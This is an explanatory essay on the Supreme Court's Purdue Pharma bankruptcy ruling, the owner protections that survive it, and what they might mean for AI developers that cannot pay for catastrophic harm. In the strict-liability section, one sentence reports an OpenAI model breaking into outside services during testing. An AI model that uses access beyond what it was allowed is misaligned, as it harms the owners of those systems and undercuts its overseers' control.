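# Harrington v. Purdue Pharma and whether bankruptcy could shield AI companies and their owners from liability

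## The Purdue bankruptcy and what the Supreme Court decided

*Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* is a US Supreme Court decision of June 27, 2024, about how far a bankruptcy can protect people who have not filed for bankruptcy themselves. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy while facing thousands of lawsuits, but its owners, the Sackler family, did not. The family offered billions of dollars to Purdue's creditors on condition that nobody could sue the Sacklers over opioids again. A bankruptcy court approved the deal, which would have bound even the victims who refused it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that bankruptcy law does not give courts the power to impose such a deal on people who refuse it.

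The case concerned a drug, but the same problem can arise whenever a company's product injures more people than the company can afford to compensate. Its owners may then want to use the company's bankruptcy to end their own exposure to lawsuits. AI developers could find themselves in that position. Commentary on AI liability is mostly about how much a company could pay and seldom covers the Purdue ruling, so readers largely have to infer what the ruling means for AI companies.

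### The opioid lawsuits and the $11 billion

Three Sackler brothers bought Purdue in 1952, and two branches of the family still owned it when OxyContin reached the market in the mid-1990s. For years Purdue advertised that the pill posed no threat of addiction because it released the drug slowly, according to *In Re: Purdue Pharma* (2023), the Second Circuit Court of Appeals ruling that the Supreme Court later reversed. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug and agreed to pay more than $600 million.

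A second wave of suits began around 2014, and these plaintiffs sued the Sackler family as well as the company. In the district court's bankruptcy decision, *In Re: Purdue Pharma*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2021) attributed the change to evidence from the consolidated federal litigation in Ohio. Company records and testimony showed that certain Sacklers had pushed for higher sales targets than Purdue's executives recommended and had gone along on sales visits to doctors.

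"We will be sued," David Sackler wrote to two relatives in 2007. From 2008 to 2016 Purdue paid about $11 billion to Sackler trusts and holding companies, which reduced its total assets by 75 percent. McMahon put the payments at $10.4 billion between 2008 and 2017, and found that more than half went into offshore companies or into trusts designed to keep the money from creditors. The family's annual share of company revenue rose from about 15 percent to about 70 percent after 2007, according to *Supreme Court Reverses Purdue*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's account of the decision.

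Creditors can sometimes reverse payments like these as fraudulent transfers. A payment qualifies if the company made it to keep money from its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. Several states had accused the Sacklers of fraudulent transfers, but no court had tried the claims when Purdue filed for bankruptcy.

### The filing and the family's offer

Purdue filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2019, under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company reorganize or sell its business under court supervision. The filing made Purdue the debtor. The Sacklers were nondebtors because they had not filed themselves, and most of the case depends on that difference.

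When a debtor files for bankruptcy, all of its property passes into an estate held for the benefit of its creditors. Purdue's estate was worth about $1.8 billion, while the claims against Purdue and the Sackler family totaled, on paper, more than $40 trillion. Filing also triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits against the debtor, and this stopped almost 3,000 actions against Purdue. The stay did not cover the Sacklers, so Purdue had to request a separate order to freeze the more than 400 suits against them. The bankruptcy court granted it that October.

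A debtor that gets through Chapter 11 receives a discharge, which cancels its old debts. Even creditors who voted against the reorganization plan lose their claims. In return, the debtor must make virtually everything it owns available to its creditors.

The estate includes the debtor's own legal claims against others, which judges often call "derivative claims." Direct claims belong to the injured person, such as a patient suing the people who misled her with deceptive marketing. This distinction matters for every later attempt to shield an owner. The claim to recover the $11 billion belonged to the estate because the payments had emptied Purdue's accounts, so Purdue could settle it on behalf of all its creditors at once. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit treated that power as well settled.

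Besides settling Purdue's claims against them, the Sacklers wanted a third-party release, a term in the plan that ends outsiders' claims against a nondebtor. Theirs was nonconsensual, meaning it would bind claimants who had not agreed to it. In return for what one of its conditions called "global peace," the family first offered $4.275 billion over about nine years, then $4.325 billion. Robert Drain, the bankruptcy judge, narrowed the release to claims in which Purdue's own conduct was a legal cause or a legally relevant factor, but it still covered fraud and willful misconduct. As McMahon pointed out, the Sacklers could not have shed such claims by filing for bankruptcy themselves, so the release would have given them more protection than a discharge while requiring less of them.

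Creditors nonetheless cast more than 120,000 votes on the plan, over 95 percent of them in favor. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in the Supreme Court's opinion that only about 20 percent of eligible creditors responded, Roll Call reported. The law counts only the votes cast, so the plan passed comfortably, but nobody knows what the other creditors wanted.

The courts then disagreed three times in under three years. Drain confirmed the plan in September 2021. He reasoned that the family's fortune, also about $11 billion by his estimate, was spread across trusts that creditors would struggle to reach. He also worried about the Department of Justice's $2 billion claim, which exceeded the value of the estate and would rank ahead of everyone else's if Purdue were liquidated. Under the plan, the department would give up most of that claim.

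McMahon threw the plan out that December. Appeals courts had been split for decades on whether bankruptcy judges could impose such releases, and her own circuit had said only that they should do so rarely. "Either statutory authority exists or it does not," she wrote, and she found none. The Sacklers then raised their offer to between $5.5 and $6 billion, and the eight states and the District of Columbia that had appealed dropped their opposition. In May 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reinstated the plan. William Harrington, the U.S. Trustee (a Justice Department official who supervises bankruptcy cases), took the case to the Supreme Court.

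### Justice Gorsuch's reading of the statute

Gorsuch wrote for himself and Justices Thomas, Alito, Barrett and Jackson. He began with section 1123(b) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lists what a Chapter 11 plan may contain. The first five paragraphs name specific provisions, and the sixth is a catch-all that allows "any other appropriate provision not inconsistent with the applicable provisions of this title." Purdue's side argued that nothing in the Code forbids releasing a nondebtor, and that a release that makes the plan work must therefore be "appropriate."

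The majority relied on an old rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. A sign that bars "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles" from a park, for example, probably does not bar a pram. Gorsuch reasoned that the first five paragraphs of section 1123(b) all concern the debtor and its dealings with creditors, so the catch-all that follows does not include the "radically different" power to wipe out one outsider's claim against another. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Court reasoned that Congress could have written that "everything not expressly prohibited is permitted" if it had meant the catch-all to reach that far.

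Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, called this "dead wrong" and denied that the common thread existed. He noted that plans routinely release derivative claims against nondebtors and bind even the creditors who object. The majority replied that derivative claims belong to the debtor's estate, so a plan that settles them is still dealing with the debtor's property. The victims' own claims against the Sacklers never belonged to Purdue. The majority seems right on this point, and its reasoning still lets a bankrupt company settle one part of an owner's liability, the claims that belong to the estate.

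The majority then turned to the Code's rules on discharge. Only a debtor can receive a discharge, and only after surrendering its assets, and some debts survive even then. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy, and their best offer "still fell well short of the $11 billion" they had taken out of Purdue. The plan's defenders objected that the family was getting a release, not a discharge. Gorsuch dismissed this as a word game. Kavanaugh thought the difference was real, because a discharge clears a debtor's old debts generally, while the Sackler release covered only claims connected with Purdue.

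In 1994 Congress added section 524(g) to the Code for asbestos bankruptcies, modeled on that of Johns-Manville. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so Manville faced claims from people who did not yet know they were ill. Under section 524(g) the company funds a trust, and the court orders present and future victims to seek payment from the trust alone. The order can also protect some nondebtors, including owners and managers, if it is fair to future claimants in light of what those people contribute. *The Supreme Court Sack[ler]s Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11* (2024), a law review essay, explains that the conditions are strict. The injured claimants must approve by a 75 percent vote, and the court appoints someone to represent victims who have not yet come forward.

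Gorsuch reasoned that because Congress had written a narrow exception in section 524(g), the catch-all was unlikely to permit the same thing in every case. Kavanaugh had a good textual answer. When Congress passed section 524(g), it attached a note saying that nothing in it should impair any other authority courts had to issue such orders. But the note only preserves authority that courts already had, and the justices disagreed about whether they had any.

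The Court also made two smaller points. Section 105(a) lets bankruptcy courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Code, but it could not authorize Purdue's plan because it only lets courts carry out powers found elsewhere in the Code. And no one had shown the Court an American statute or case from 1800 to 1978, when Congress enacted the present Code, that allowed what the plan did.

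### The dissent, and who was right about the victims

Kavanaugh's dissent, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor and Kagan joined, is 54 pages long, compared with 20 for the majority opinion. The dissent's account of what happens to victims without a release is more persuasive than its reading of the statute.

If everyone remained free to sue the Sacklers, the first few claimants to win judgments would collect what they could reach, leaving nothing for others with equally bad injuries. Bankruptcy exists largely to prevent this race, which Kavanaugh called a "collective-action problem," by gathering the assets in one place and dividing them fairly. He also warned that suits against the Sacklers could deplete Purdue's own estate, which was supposed to pay victims, because the company had promised in 2004 to cover its directors' and officers' legal costs, settlements and judgments.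 The family's contribution, at least three times the size of that estate, would disappear as well. Without the releases, he wrote, there was "no good reason to believe" that any victim would ever recover anything, and he likened what remained to a lottery ticket.

He could also point out that bankruptcy courts had approved nondebtor releases for decades, in cases over the Dalkon Shield contraceptive, breast implants and sexual abuse in the Boy Scouts. Appeals courts had developed tests to limit the releases.

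Gorsuch did not dispute that the problem was real, but he concluded that the catch-all provision did not give bankruptcy judges a "roving commission" to solve it. He described policy arguments on both sides, including the U.S. Trustee's view that the Sacklers might make a better offer if they were still exposed to lawsuits, and left the choice to Congress.

The facts give the Trustee's view some support. The Sacklers added more than a billion dollars after McMahon struck down the first release, and after the Supreme Court's ruling Purdue negotiated a replacement settlement worth $7.4 billion in total. Kavanaugh's point about the company's promise to its directors was also weaker than it sounds, because the promise lapsed if a court finally decided that a director had not acted in good faith, although Purdue had to advance the legal fees in the meantime. Purdue could also pursue the estate's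 own claim to the $11 billion on behalf of all creditors, without their racing one another to collect. Still, the dissent's worry was not foolish. Victims waited longer for their money, and an owner with less to lose than the Sacklers, or with better-hidden assets, might have refused to settle.

Legal scholars had been debating the larger question for some time. In *Against Bankruptcy*, published a few months before the ruling, Gluck, Burch and Zimmerman (2024) object to using bankruptcy to cut off mass litigation early. They argue that bankruptcy courts divide up money and rarely find out who did what. Disclosure tends to concern the debtor's finances, juries hardly ever sit, and victims seldom testify. The opioid cases are good evidence for this argument, since ordinary litigation exposed the Sackler family's role, and the Sacklers had not faced a trial when Purdue filed. Gluck and colleagues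 also do not accept that victims clearly do better financially in bankruptcy. They cite payments of between $3,500 and $48,000 for opioid deaths under the Purdue plan, and warn that paying claims without testing them may overpay weak claims and underpay strong ones. They do not say that nondebtor releases are always wrong.

On the other side, *The Supreme Court Sack[ler]s Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11* concedes that the statutory case for the releases was "a bit of a stretch" but still defends the use of bankruptcy for mass torts, which are wrongs that injure many people. Its best argument is that only bankruptcy gathers all the claims, including future ones. Federal courts can pool lawsuits from around the country before one judge, but that judge has no power over cases in state courts or over people who have not yet sued. Class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone, have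 been nearly useless for mass injuries since two Supreme Court decisions in the 1990s. In response to concerns about the dignity of a day in court, the essay notes that the victims who voted overwhelmingly preferred a deal.

That last argument relies heavily on a vote in which most of those eligible did not participate. Still, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gluck and colleagues accept that bankruptcy does less damage once trials have tested the claims, and they object mainly to companies that file before anyone has learned much about those claims. On that view, the timing of a filing matters at least as much as the release. For a new technology, where courts have not yet settled who is liable for what, an early bankruptcy would do more damage than a later one. This is an inference from their argument, which does not concern AI.

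### What the Court left open

The holding covers nonconsensual releases of claims against nondebtors in Chapter 11 plans, outside asbestos cases. On the last page of his opinion, Gorsuch wrote that consensual releases remain available, but the Court declined to say what counts as consent. A claimant who signs a form has surely consented. It is much less clear whether someone consents by ignoring a notice that offered a chance to opt out, and lower courts have since had to address that question. In a case like Purdue's, where about four in five creditors never returned a ballot, the answer could determine whether a release protects an owner from most claimants or only a few.

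The Court also took no position on plans that pay the claims against the nondebtor in full. It did not say whether courts must unwind plans that contain nonconsensual releases and had already taken effect. Purdue's plan had been on hold, so that question did not arise. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P. and the Future of Nonconsensual Third-Party Releases* (2024), the law firm O'Melveny expected most completed plans to survive, because courts often dismiss appeals against a reorganization that they can no longer practically reverse. The firm saw real uncertainty for plans that had been confirmed but not yet carried out.

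The decision interprets the Bankruptcy Code. The Court did not find such releases unconstitutional, though some summaries say it did, and McMahon had likewise declined to decide the constitutional objections to the release. Congress could therefore authorize these releases, for opioids or any other product, and the Congressional Research Service suggests the asbestos provision as a possible model. Opponents would probably then raise the constitutional arguments that the Court did not need to answer. Some commentators already doubt that the asbestos releases are valid.

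## Protections that bankruptcy still offers after the ruling

The Supreme Court ruled out one protection, the nonconsensual third-party release, but five others survive in some form: releases by consent, settlements of estate claims, temporary injunctions, the Texas two-step and free-and-clear sales. They protect different people from different claims, and companies often combine them. The main rulings on them come from other industries, so applying them to AI developers is an inference.

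### Releases by consent

A claimant can agree to release a direct claim against a nondebtor, usually for money. The release protects whoever the plan names, which may include owners, directors, lenders and business partners. Since June 2024, courts have mostly argued about what counts as consent. Under an opt-in plan, claimants keep their claims unless they tick a box to grant the release, while under an opt-out plan, silence can count as consent unless they tick a box to refuse. Counting silence as consent helps an owner most when most creditors ignore the ballot, as they did with Purdue's first plan.

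Many bankruptcy judges accepted opt-out releases soon after the ruling. Judge Christopher Lopez in Houston saw "nothing improper" in them when he approved the plan of Robertshaw, an appliance-parts maker, and a New York court ruled similarly for Spirit Airlines in 2025. Cadwalader's *Silence Is Not Always Golden* describes opt-out releases as customary since Purdue, provided creditors receive proper notice.

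Other judges refused to treat a failure to opt out as consent. The *Tonawanda Coke* court in western New York held that the "mere ability to opt out" does not establish consent, as Cadwalader notes. In *Smallhold*, a Delaware case from September 2024, Judge Craig Goldblatt took a middle position. He thought courts could no longer compare a creditor who ignores a release notice to a defendant who ignores a lawsuit and loses by default, as some had done. A default judgment grants only what a court could have ordered after a contest, and after *Purdue* no court can order a nonconsensual release. Goldblatt would bind creditors who voted and left the opt-out box empty, but not creditors who never returned a ballot.

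A recent Delaware plan shows how this works. Village Roadshow Entertainment Group, a film company that had sold off its businesses, set out the voting rules in capital letters on the first page of its *Disclosure Statement for the Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Liquidation* (2026). Creditors who return a ballot "will be deemed to consent" to the third-party releases if they vote for the plan, or if they don't vote for it and don't opt out. Creditors who don't return a ballot release nobody. A creditor who likes the plan therefore cannot vote for it and keep a claim against a third party covered by the releases.

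In the most important ruling against opt-outs, Judge Denise Cote of the federal district court in Manhattan struck the releases from the Brazilian airline Gol's plan on December 1, 2025. "Outside of rare exceptions, consent cannot be implied from silence," she wrote, as quoted by Dechert. Gol had compared its procedure to a class action, which binds members who do not opt out. Cote answered that class actions have safeguards that Gol's plan lacked. Mark Roe of Harvard Law School said in Bloomberg Law's *Gol Bankruptcy Ruling Narrows Gap Over Liability Shield Consent* that courts had broadly accepted opt-outs until then and that her decision could slow the trend, though an appeals court would carry more weight. Gol appealed to the Second Circuit, according to Mondaq's *Second Circuit to Address Opt-Out Third-Party Releases Post-Purdue*.

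New York's bankruptcy court soon settled on something close to the Delaware compromise. In the case of Azul, another Brazilian airline, it upheld an opt-out that bound only creditors who returned their ballots (Chafetz and Seltzer, *Opt Out or Opt In Third-Party Releases After Azul*).

Judge Wendy Kinsella's decision in the bankruptcy of the Catholic Diocese of Syracuse may be the one to watch for mass injuries. She allowed opt-outs for abuse claimants, reasoning that their official committee, which represented people with the same type of claim and common facts, could act "as the de facto class representative." Cooley's *Opting Out of the Opt-Out* (2025) leaves open whether other courts will follow her. Her reasoning might suit thousands of users harmed in the same way by one chatbot, but it would poorly suit an AI disaster that injured some people, bankrupted others and damaged public infrastructure,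 because no single committee could represent all the victims. Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event* reported that bankruptcy judges were still grappling with the Purdue decision in September 2026.

### How Purdue's new plan obtained its releases

Purdue avoided this argument by having creditors opt in to the releases. Judge Sean Lane of the New York bankruptcy court approved the replacement plan in November 2025, after more than 99 percent of voting creditors supported it. The Sacklers will pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. Every creditor with a valid claim shares in the part that settles the estate's claims against the family. The rest goes only to creditors who release their direct claims against the Sacklers.

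Claimants had until March 1, 2026 to opt in to the release, and voting for the plan did not count as opting in. Those who declined can still sue the Sacklers and collect from the estate, but they receive nothing from the money set aside for direct claims. Some objectors called this coercion. Lane replied that nobody had to sign, which answers the objection that the plan defied the Supreme Court.

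Victims were still under pressure to settle. The Sacklers may deduct certain costs of fighting the holdouts from what they owe under the settlement, so a victim who sues may reduce what other victims receive. Anyone suing alone would also face a family with expensive lawyers and trusts in Jersey that, according to one of the family's experts, creditors might never reach. The Sacklers' most powerful opponents were the states, and they settled through ordinary negotiation. All 55 eligible attorneys general, from states and territories, signed on in June 2025.

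The plan took effect on May 1, 2026. The Sackler family paid more than $1.5 billion that day and owes about $1.4 billion more in three yearly installments ending in May 2029, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid*, 2026). Purdue paid about $900 million and ceased to exist. Its business passed to Knoa Pharma, a new company that may not market opioids. Opponents had failed to get the plan paused while they appealed, according to the docket tracker ElevenFlo.

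Individual victims have fared worse than the headline figure suggests. The plan reserves about $865 million for them, and by May administrators had rejected around 40 percent of their claims, according to a Reuters review cited in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026). Collecting from the family has also taken effort. In late October 2026, Lane refused to reconsider the sale of Richard Sackler's mansion in Greenwich, Connecticut, which the family had pledged as security for its payments. Sackler and his wife, Lin Gao, called it their house, which Lane described as a stubborn fiction. The couple plan to appeal.

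### Settling the estate's claims

An owner can get more protection without creditors' individual consent when the claims belong to the estate, because a plan can settle those claims for every creditor, including those who voted against it. Such a settlement typically protects owners and managers accused of draining the company's assets or mismanaging it.

Court approval is the main safeguard, and the standard is lenient. As Lane explained, a judge decides whether the settlement is fair and in the estate's interest without holding a trial on the claims. The judge rejects it only if it "falls below the lowest point in the range of reasonableness." Courts in New York weigh seven factors, including the chance of winning at trial, the difficulty of collecting and whether the two sides bargained at arm's length.

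Purdue had a strong record on these points. Four directors with no earlier ties to the Sacklers investigated the family for 22 months. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the official creditors' committee obtained sole authority to sue on the estate's behalf, and it had a 203-page draft complaint ready. One expert examined 37 transfers worth about $1.4 billion and concluded that the Sacklers had not given reasonable value for them. The family's experts replied that $4.6 billion of other payments had covered taxes and were legitimate. Lane did not have to decide who was right. An unchallenged analysis estimated that creditors would recover at least $7.4 billion under the plan and at most $3.4 billion in a liquidation, with $2 billion of the smaller sum going to the Department of Justice.

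Much therefore depends on which claims belong to the estate, and a recent appeals ruling gave the estate more of them. Whittaker, Clark & Daniels, a talc supplier, sold its business to the chemical distributor Brenntag in 2004 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. People with cancer wanted to sue Brenntag as the supplier's successor. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and New Jersey, held that those claims belonged to the bankruptcy estate. Although the injuries were personal, the claims belonged to the estate because any creditor could have used the same argument to make Brenntag pay.

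For an AI company, this suggests a rough division between claims that belong to the bankruptcy estate and claims that belong to victims. If founders or investors took out large sums before a collapse, the estate could sue to recover the money or settle for less. A victim's claim that a founder personally misled the public about a model's dangers would be a direct claim, and a bankruptcy plan could not release the founder from it without the victim's consent.

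### Temporary injunctions for nondebtors

The automatic stay protects only the debtor, with one exception for owners. It stops individual creditors from pursuing the estate's claims against them, because those claims are the debtor's property. To protect a nondebtor from direct claims, the debtor has to ask for an injunction, which delays the claims but does not cancel them. The debtor usually argues that the suits would distract key managers, use up shared insurance or require the company to pay because it promised to cover its directors' costs.

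Before June 2024, debtors could also argue that a pause made sense because the plan would eventually release the nondebtor. Goldblatt rejected that argument less than three weeks after the Supreme Court's decision. Parlement Technologies, which had owned the social network Parler, had asked him to halt a lawsuit by its former chief executive against several former officers and directors, and he refused. He said that a debtor could still get an injunction if its managers needed to concentrate on the reorganization, or if a pause might lead to a settlement that the claimants would accept. Two days later, a bankruptcy judge in Illinois granted nondebtors a short pause on similar grounds in *Coast to Coast Leasing*.

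Repeated short pauses can protect defendants for years. The injunction protecting the Sacklers began in October 2019, and the bankruptcy court kept extending it after the Supreme Court's ruling while the parties negotiated. The family lost its release but still avoided opioid trials for well over five years. Delay helps defendants considerably, since witnesses forget, some plaintiffs die, and others settle because they need the money. AI developers commonly depend on a few founders and researchers, so they could argue more plausibly than most companies that lawsuits would distract key people.

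### The Texas two-step

In a Texas two-step, a solvent company tries to get the benefits of bankruptcy without entering it. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy*, a *Texas Law Review* article, explains how this works. The company first uses a Texas law that lets it divide in two and assign its assets and debts between the halves as it likes. One new company takes the business, and the other takes the lawsuits and a promise of funding from the first. Only the company with the lawsuits files for bankruptcy, but the operating business, its parent and their shareholders hope to be freed from the claims too.

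Johnson & Johnson tried this three times to deal with about 38,000 suits alleging that its talc powder caused cancer. In October 2021 it put them into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Johnson & Johnson offered $2 billion for a trust and promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of its consumer business, at least $61.5 billion. The filing froze the lawsuits. Mann reported in *Wealthy companies are shielding themselves from lawsuits using a bankruptcy strategy* that Hanna Wilt, a plaintiff with mesothelioma, died at 27 while her case was on hold.

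In January 2023 the Third Circuit rejected the filing because of the funding promise. It ruled that a company must be in financial distress to file for Chapter 11 in good faith, and that a company with $61.5 billion in backing was not in distress.

LTL filed again in April 2023, about two hours after the court formally dismissed its first case. This time it had a weaker funding promise and offered $8.9 billion over 25 years. The bankruptcy judge in New Jersey dismissed the case that July because LTL was still not in immediate distress, and the Third Circuit agreed a year later.

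Johnson & Johnson made its third attempt in Houston, where a new subsidiary, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in September 2024 with an offer worth about $8 billion over 25 years. Because the talc suits alleged asbestos contamination, the company hoped to use section 524(g), the asbestos provision, and it said that 83 percent of claimants had voted in favor. Judge Lopez, who had approved Robertshaw's opt-outs, rejected the plan in March 2025. He found that many of the votes should not count, partly because lawyers had voted for clients without proper authority, and that the plan's releases of nondebtors went further than the law allowed. Johnson & Johnson did not appeal. It returned to fighting the cases in ordinary courts and said it would take back about $7 billion it had set aside for a settlement.

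The first two failures show a difficulty built into the two-step. If the operating business promises the new company too much funding, the new company is not in distress and has no reason to be in bankruptcy, but if it promises too little, creditors can attack the split as a fraudulent transfer. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* also objects that the business picks the managers of the company that holds the lawsuits, so nobody running either company has a duty to put victims first. The article still argues that the two-step has value, because it keeps a working business running and treats early and late victims alike, and proposes that Congress regulate it.

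The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina, is less strict than the Third Circuit. In August 2025 it allowed the bankruptcy of Bestwall, a company Georgia-Pacific had created in 2017 to hold its asbestos suits, to continue. The court ruled that a company does not have to be insolvent for a bankruptcy court to hear its case.

An AI developer could file in North Carolina too, but it would have trouble completing the case. Asbestos companies can seek a section 524(g) order that permanently protects the parent. No equivalent exists for AI, so after Purdue the developer would have to persuade claimants one by one or settle whatever claims belonged to the estate. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning in the Brenntag case, the estate's claims might include many of those against the operating business. Companies that can comfortably pay would fail the Third Circuit's distress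 test, and a developer would meet it most easily after a disaster large enough to threaten the whole company.

### Free-and-clear sales

A company that cannot survive on its own can sell its business instead. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a debtor, with the court's approval, to sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property." The Third Circuit held in 2003, in a dispute over American Airlines' 2001 purchase of TWA, that this language can also free a buyer from claims that it inherited the seller's liabilities. Creditors are then left to seek payment from the sale proceeds.

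Under section 1141(d)(3), the seller itself receives no discharge if it is a corporation that liquidates substantially all its property and stops doing business. Its debts, including any owed to victims, survive, but there is usually nothing left to collect. The Village Roadshow companies, for example, sold their film library, their rights to sequels and remakes, and their studio business, then proposed a plan that would put the remaining money into trusts for creditors and dissolve the companies. Character.AI has also chosen to sell its business through bankruptcy.

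The buyer's protection is strong but has limits, as the General Motors case shows. In 2009 the old GM sold its business to a new company, free and clear, without telling owners of certain cars about a dangerous ignition switch. In 2016 the Second Circuit held that the sale order could not block those owners' claims, because the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not properly notified them. The order also did not cover claims based on the new company's own conduct.

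People injured after the sale are harder to bind, since nobody could have notified them. In 2012 a federal court in New York let a FedEx driver sue the buyer of a truck manufacturer's business over a crash in 2008. The manufacturer had built the truck in 1994 and sold the business in 2003.

Under these limits, a buyer that keeps running a purchased AI model would probably be liable for harm the model causes after the sale, as the new GM was for its own conduct. If the seller knew from internal tests that the model was dangerous and hid the results, users injured before the sale could argue that they never had proper notice. A buyer that takes only the computers and office leases faces much less risk of liability.

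The Purdue decision did not weaken bankruptcy sales, and a sale can protect releases that predate the decision. The Boy Scouts' bankruptcy plan, which took effect in 2023, included nonconsensual releases and sold insurance policies back to the insurers. In May 2025 the Third Circuit declined to remove the releases, because the Bankruptcy Code protects good-faith buyers from appeals once a sale has closed, and the insurers had paid for the policies on terms that included the releases.

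### The company, its owners and the buyer

Owners benefit most directly from consensual releases, estate settlements and temporary injunctions. Of these, only an estate settlement can permanently end claims over a creditor's objection, and it does not cover direct claims. The two-step is meant to protect the operating company and its parent, and it has worked better at delaying trials than at ending liability. A free-and-clear sale protects the buyer. The seller's owners benefit only indirectly, because the sale leaves behind a company with little worth suing for, and they can still face direct claims.

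## Limited liability and AI companies that could not pay for the harm they cause

Most owners of a failed company do not need protection in bankruptcy, because they owe nothing. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If an AI developer caused $50 billion of harm and could pay only $20 billion, its victims would not recover the other $30 billion. Someone who owned its shares through a pension fund would lose only the value of those shares.

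Owners can still have to pay in two ways. They are liable for wrongs they commit themselves, such as lying to the public about a product's dangers. A court can also pierce the corporate veil, disregarding limited liability and making the owners pay the company's debts. Courts rarely do this. A company's inability to pay is not enough by itself, and the owners must usually have abused the corporate form, for instance by mixing the company's money with their own.

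Victims can therefore go unpaid for three reasons. The company may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Its owners may owe nothing. Or an owner may owe damages but obtain a release. The Purdue ruling affects only the releases. It does not give a judgment-proof company more money or make any shareholder liable who was not liable before.

### The judgment-proof argument

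A company's inability to pay can also make it less careful. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1986 that a company that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Friedman (2025) applies this reasoning to AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. He argues that a developer's liability stops at what it can pay and that victims absorb the rest. He suggests that an AI attack on infrastructure could do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage.

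Suppose a developer's model has a 1 percent chance of causing $125 billion in harm, and the developer has $20 billion to lose. The expected cost is $1.25 billion to society (1 percent of $125 billion) but only $200 million to the developer (1 percent of $20 billion). A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would leave society $750 million better off but the developer $300 million worse off, so a developer that looked only at its own finances would decline it.

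A company can also reduce how much it has to lose. *Designing Designer Bankruptcy* explains that a subsidiary's creditors can reach the subsidiary's assets but not its parent's. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warned that companies could use such structures to bring about the "death of liability," in which the company that causes an injury owns very little and the rest of its corporate group keeps its assets. An AI group could, for instance, put a risky model in one subsidiary and its data centers and cash in others. The group would then stand to lose only what it had left in the risky model's subsidiary, rather than the $20 billion in the earlier example.

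For the largest developers, though, $20 billion is far too low. The Associated Press put Anthropic's stock-market value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day in November 2026, which is 14 times the damage from Katrina. A developer with that much to lose would count the full $1.25 billion and pay for the precaution. Friedman's view that no single AI firm could cover a disaster the size of Katrina now looks too strong, although the argument still applies to smaller developers.

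However, a company with a high market value may still be unable to pay for a disaster. Its market value reflects what investors will pay for a share of its future profits, and it would fall after a disaster, just when the company needed to borrow or sell new shares to pay its victims. This weakens compensation more than deterrence, because shareholders lose money when the share price collapses whether or not the victims are paid. The prospect of that loss can give the company good reason to be careful even if it could not pay for the harm.

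The original argument applies again if the harm is a million deaths. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, uses this as an example of a harm that would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Damages of more than $1.75 million per death would exceed Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion. At an assumed $10 million per death, the harm would total $10 trillion, and a 1 percent chance of it would have an expected cost to society of $100 billion. Anthropic's shareholders would bear at most $17.5 billion of that expected cost, so they would have no financial reason to pay $20 billion to remove the risk.

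All these figures assume that the victims would win in court. Weil writes that under ordinary negligence law, victims must prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If victims of the $125 billion disaster had a one-in-three chance of winning, even Anthropic's expected liability would be only about $417 million, and it would decline the $500 million precaution.

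Weil would solve this with strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes the same after an OpenAI model broke into outside services during testing. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that risk physical harm. Strict liability would make victims more likely to win, but it would not increase the amount a developer can pay.

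### Whether the Purdue ruling deters AI owners

If a developer cannot pay, the next place to look for money is its owners. After *Purdue*, they can no longer count on the developer's bankruptcy to end the lawsuits against them, which might make them more careful. That argument needs four premises:

1. The owner is personally liable for the harm.
2. The owner has wealth outside the company.
3. The owner needs a release to protect that wealth.
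4. Claimants can refuse to give one.

All four premises fit the Sacklers, at least on the plaintiffs' allegations, because the suits concerned the family's own conduct and the family had taken about $11 billion out of Purdue. How well the premises fit the owners of AI companies depends on the kind of owner. The analysis below is inferred from the ruling and general legal rules.

A founder who controls an AI company comes closest to the Sacklers' position. Elon Musk, for example, expected to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes in SpaceX after its share sale, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Voting control alone does not make a founder liable, but overriding safety staff to release a dangerous model might. It is less certain that the founder would have the money to pay. A founder whose fortune is mostly company shares would lose much of it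 in the disaster, but one who had sold shares over the years would have wealth outside the company, as the Sacklers did.

Such a founder also might not need a release. The company's insurance might cover the claims, or the founder could file for personal bankruptcy, which can cancel debts for ordinary negligence but generally not for fraud or deliberate injury. *Purdue* therefore matters most to a founder who has money outside the company and is accused of serious wrongdoing. Claimants could refuse to release that founder, although some courts would treat their silence as consent.

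The argument's first premise is false for a passive shareholder. A pension fund that owns 1 percent of a developer has plenty of other wealth, but it doesn't owe the developer's debts, so it needs no release. Its main legal risk is a fraudulent-transfer claim if the developer paid it large dividends while insolvent, and the bankruptcy estate could settle that claim.

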